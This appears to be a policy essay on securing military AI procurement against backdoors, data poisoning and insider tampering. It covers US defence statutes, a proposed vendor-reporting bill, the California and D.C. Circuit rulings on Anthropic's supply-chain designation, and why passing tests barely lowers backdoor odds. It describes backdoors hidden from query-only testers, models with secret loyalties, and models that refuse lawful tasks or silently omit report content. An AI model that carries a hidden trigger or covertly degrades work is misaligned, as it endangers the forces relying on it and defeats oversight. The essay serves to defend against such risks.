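The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to put that framework into its contracts. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security, and section 1533 creates a team to develop a common way of assessing models.

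All three sections place duties on the department rather than its vendors. Section 1513 therefore doesn't entitle an officer to inspect the report summariser's fine-tuning data; the contract must give the army that right.

An older clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires many defence contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to give the department access to equipment for forensic analysis if it asks. But the clause is mainly meant to protect sensitive defence information on contractors' networks. A vendor may train its model on machines that hold no such information, and the clause doesn't apply to purchases made up solely of off-the-shelf products.

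In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Vincent reported that the eight companies that agreed in May to supply classified networks accepted "lawful operational use". These terms cover what the military may ask a model to do but not how well the model will do it, so a vendor could accept them and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful tasks or does them badly.

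This can happen without bad intent. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. The agency could at least see the refusals, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release leaves the army less time to test each one. In March 2026 the department asked industry for a vendor-neutral evaluation system. If the vendor neither writes nor runs the tests, it can't easily prepare a model to pass them. But a neutral tester who can only send queries still has to find the trigger to expose a backdoor.

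Buyers also need legal rights beyond the right to use the model. Without them, an army may not be allowed to fine-tune the model to remove a backdoor or let a third party scan it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the department's strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI as conflicted. Buyers can negotiate these rights much more easily before the purchase than after they suspect a backdoor.

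Britain and NATO rely more on general policy. The British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes senior officers responsible for how their parts of the ministry use AI. It applies to the ministry's own staff, so a supplier takes on duties only through its contract. NATO's members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability, but these do not specify what evidence a vendor must provide. British and NATO buyers, much like American ones, therefore have to negotiate for a hardware report or a scan of the weights if they want one.

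### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, would put specific duties on vendors. The defence secretary would have 180 days after passage to issue the regulations. The table matches the main duties that Vincent describes with the suspects they would help against.

| Duty | Suspect it helps against | What it could miss |
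|---|---|---|
| Disclose who has access to the weights and training | An insider or intruder | Someone on the list who misuses their access |
| Disclose security policies and measures | An insider or intruder | A measure that exists only on paper |
| Certify at least every 90 days that the information is accurate and complete | A careless vendor and, to a lesser extent, a dishonest one | A false certificate |
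| Report national security incidents, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours | An insider or intruder | Tampering that nobody noticed |
| Report material vulnerabilities and worrying conduct within seven days | An outsider who poisoned the data, once the vendor finds the effect | A backdoor that nobody has found |

The seven-day deadline starts only when the vendor discovers that the problem is material. If engineers notice in March that a model sometimes drops sentences, and the company concludes in June that this is material, it could argue that the seven days began in June. The regulations could prevent this by setting a deadline for deciding whether a problem is material.

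The list of people with access would be useful after an incident. If the army found that the summariser hid one brigade, investigators could start with the people who were able to change the model before that version was released. The list would not help if the cause was a poisoned web page.

A certificate every 90 days would also lag behind the models, because a vendor that releases a new version every month would deliver about three between certificates. The army could instead ask for a new statement with every version, tied to the hash of its file.

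The bill's $100 million threshold would probably cover the largest model developers, since the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four of them were worth up to $200 million each. A contractor paid $20 million to fine-tune a model on intelligence reports would be exempt if it had no other such work, although its staff would be well placed to plant a backdoor aimed at the army. The supplier of the base model might have no contract with the Pentagon. A large contractor could impose the same duties on its suppliers, and the army could make that a condition of purchase.

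A malicious vendor would be writing the reports about itself. The duty to certify might still deter some dishonesty, because a false certificate gives the government a clear breach to act on if the truth comes out. Individual employees who know the certificate is false would also have to sign it or keep quiet about it.

### The California ruling

The Anthropic litigation began with a dispute over contract terms. The company accepted most military uses of Claude but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court.

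The government changed its account of the danger during the California case. On 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, in his next declaration, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates. By the time the judge ruled, the government had narrowed its case to "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly subverted.

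On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to models once they were running on the department's systems. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining ground specific to Anthropic was the government's distrust of the company, which it based largely on Anthropic's public criticism. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and set the designation aside.

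In its ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California also said that the government had offered no evidence that the department's own tests would miss a hidden change, and had not claimed that its audit of Anthropic's existing software had found any wrongdoing.

The government could have offered evidence that the tests were inadequate. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any tester who can only query the model, and Lamerton and Roger had built models whose secret loyalty ordinary audits missed. Lin was right that the government hadn't offered such evidence, but this doesn't mean that the tests were adequate. However, the research applies equally to models from OpenAI or Google, so it could not have justified singling out Anthropic.

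Lin found the government's continued interest in Anthropic's models hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The day after the formal decision, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

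The government answered part of this by saying that Anthropic could alter a model "preemptively and surreptitiously", whatever the contract said. That is technically correct, and it means that no promise from Anthropic could have removed the danger. Lin concluded that the company could not have avoided the designation simply by accepting the department's terms.

### The appeals court's ruling

On 25 September the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report, quotes much of the opinion. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Judge Gregory Katsas replied for the majority that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped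 in amber".

This is a better argument than the original fear of remote shutdown, because the army will eventually want a newer version and the vendor decides how to train it. Lin had also considered future versions, but thought they created no emergency because the department decides when to deploy them and could hear Anthropic's side first.

The statutes explain much of the difference between the rulings.

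| | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | These, and also to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Hostile motive required | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

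The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a vendor that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, criticises the decision for turning a safeguard against malicious foreign spying into a potential means of coercing contractors.

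The majority did not find that Claude contained a backdoor or that Anthropic had planned one. It said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a vendor does, not why. The department also did not have to look for hidden behaviour before acting. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by every prime contractor.

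According to Bloomberg Government, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. The models that would replace Claude are also opaque and unpredictable.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at intentional subversion by deception, not at a contractor that honestly enforces disclosed restrictions. Under her reading, a secretly planted backdoor would count as a supply-chain risk, but Anthropic's published limits would not. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

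Her warning matters for security reporting as well as for contract terms. The Banks–Gillibrand bill depends on vendors telling the Pentagon promptly about weaknesses and strange behaviour. A company that fears exclusion may decide that a doubtful case isn't "material", and the army would then not learn about it. The government could reduce this fear by promising not to use a prompt report as the sole ground for a designation.

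Joel Thayer, whose brief supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander planning an operation does need to know whether the software will do the work. That is a good reason to test for refusals, or to buy from a vendor with different terms, but it isn't evidence of a secret change.

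Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stays in force in the meantime. In July the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the designation applied only to the department's contracts, although the 2018 law can apply across the whole government.

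### When trust can stand in for evidence

Neither ruling forces an army to buy from a vendor it distrusts. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. It doesn't need proof of a backdoor to make an ordinary decision to buy elsewhere. Declaring a company a security risk is much more serious, because it also shuts the company out of other contractors' military work and damages its reputation.

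Some reliance on trust is unavoidable, because passing a test may barely change the chance that a model has a backdoor. The effect of a pass is

odds after = odds before × P(pass | backdoor) ÷ P(pass | clean)

Suppose one official puts the chance of a backdoor in the summariser at 1%, and a more suspicious colleague puts it at 20%. The model then handles 10,000 ordinary reports without a fault. If the trigger appears in one report per million, a backdoored model would pass this test 99% of the time, and a clean one would always pass. The first official's estimate falls to 0.99% and the colleague's to 19.8%. They disagree almost as much as before, so the decision still depends on how much each trusted the vendor at the start.

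A test for an openly measurable bias can reduce suspicion far more. If a paired test catches 80% of biased models and passes 95% of unbiased ones, a pass lowers the probability that a model is biased from 20% to about 5%. An army should therefore rely on tests wherever they can separate good models from bad ones, rather than on a good relationship with the vendor.

Officials can also use their distrust of a vendor to decide what to test. If they fear that Anthropic's views on autonomous weapons will affect the next version of Claude, they can compare its performance on tasks about that subject with its performance on equally difficult tasks about neutral subjects. They would soon find any open refusals, and with enough tasks they could also detect a drop in quality. This would be cheaper than replacing the vendor, and the army could run the same test on every competitor.

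A vendor's public objections are weak evidence that it will commit sabotage. A company that planned to subvert a model would have good reason to sign the contract quietly and keep its access. Anthropic instead told the department which uses it opposed and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. A vendor's willingness to sign an "any lawful use" clause is equally weak evidence that its model is clean.

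Better grounds for trust are things that are hard to fake, such as a record of reporting faults promptly, or ownership that gives a hostile government no influence. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Such vetting examines a company and its people, so it lowers the risk from a malicious vendor and, to some extent, from an insider. But it cannot replace evidence about poisoned web pages, which an honest vendor can also train on unknowingly.

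How far an army can trust a vendor also depends on the harm that would result if the trust were misplaced. An army might reasonably accept a vendor's word for a tool that drafts routine letters, since staff read the letters before sending them. For the report summariser, it could accept a trusted vendor's model if analysts read a random share of the original reports in full. If the model omits the brigade when summarising ten reports, analysts who read 5% of the originals have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of those ten. With a targeting system, the first error may kill someone, and a breach-of-contract claim would come too late to prevent that.
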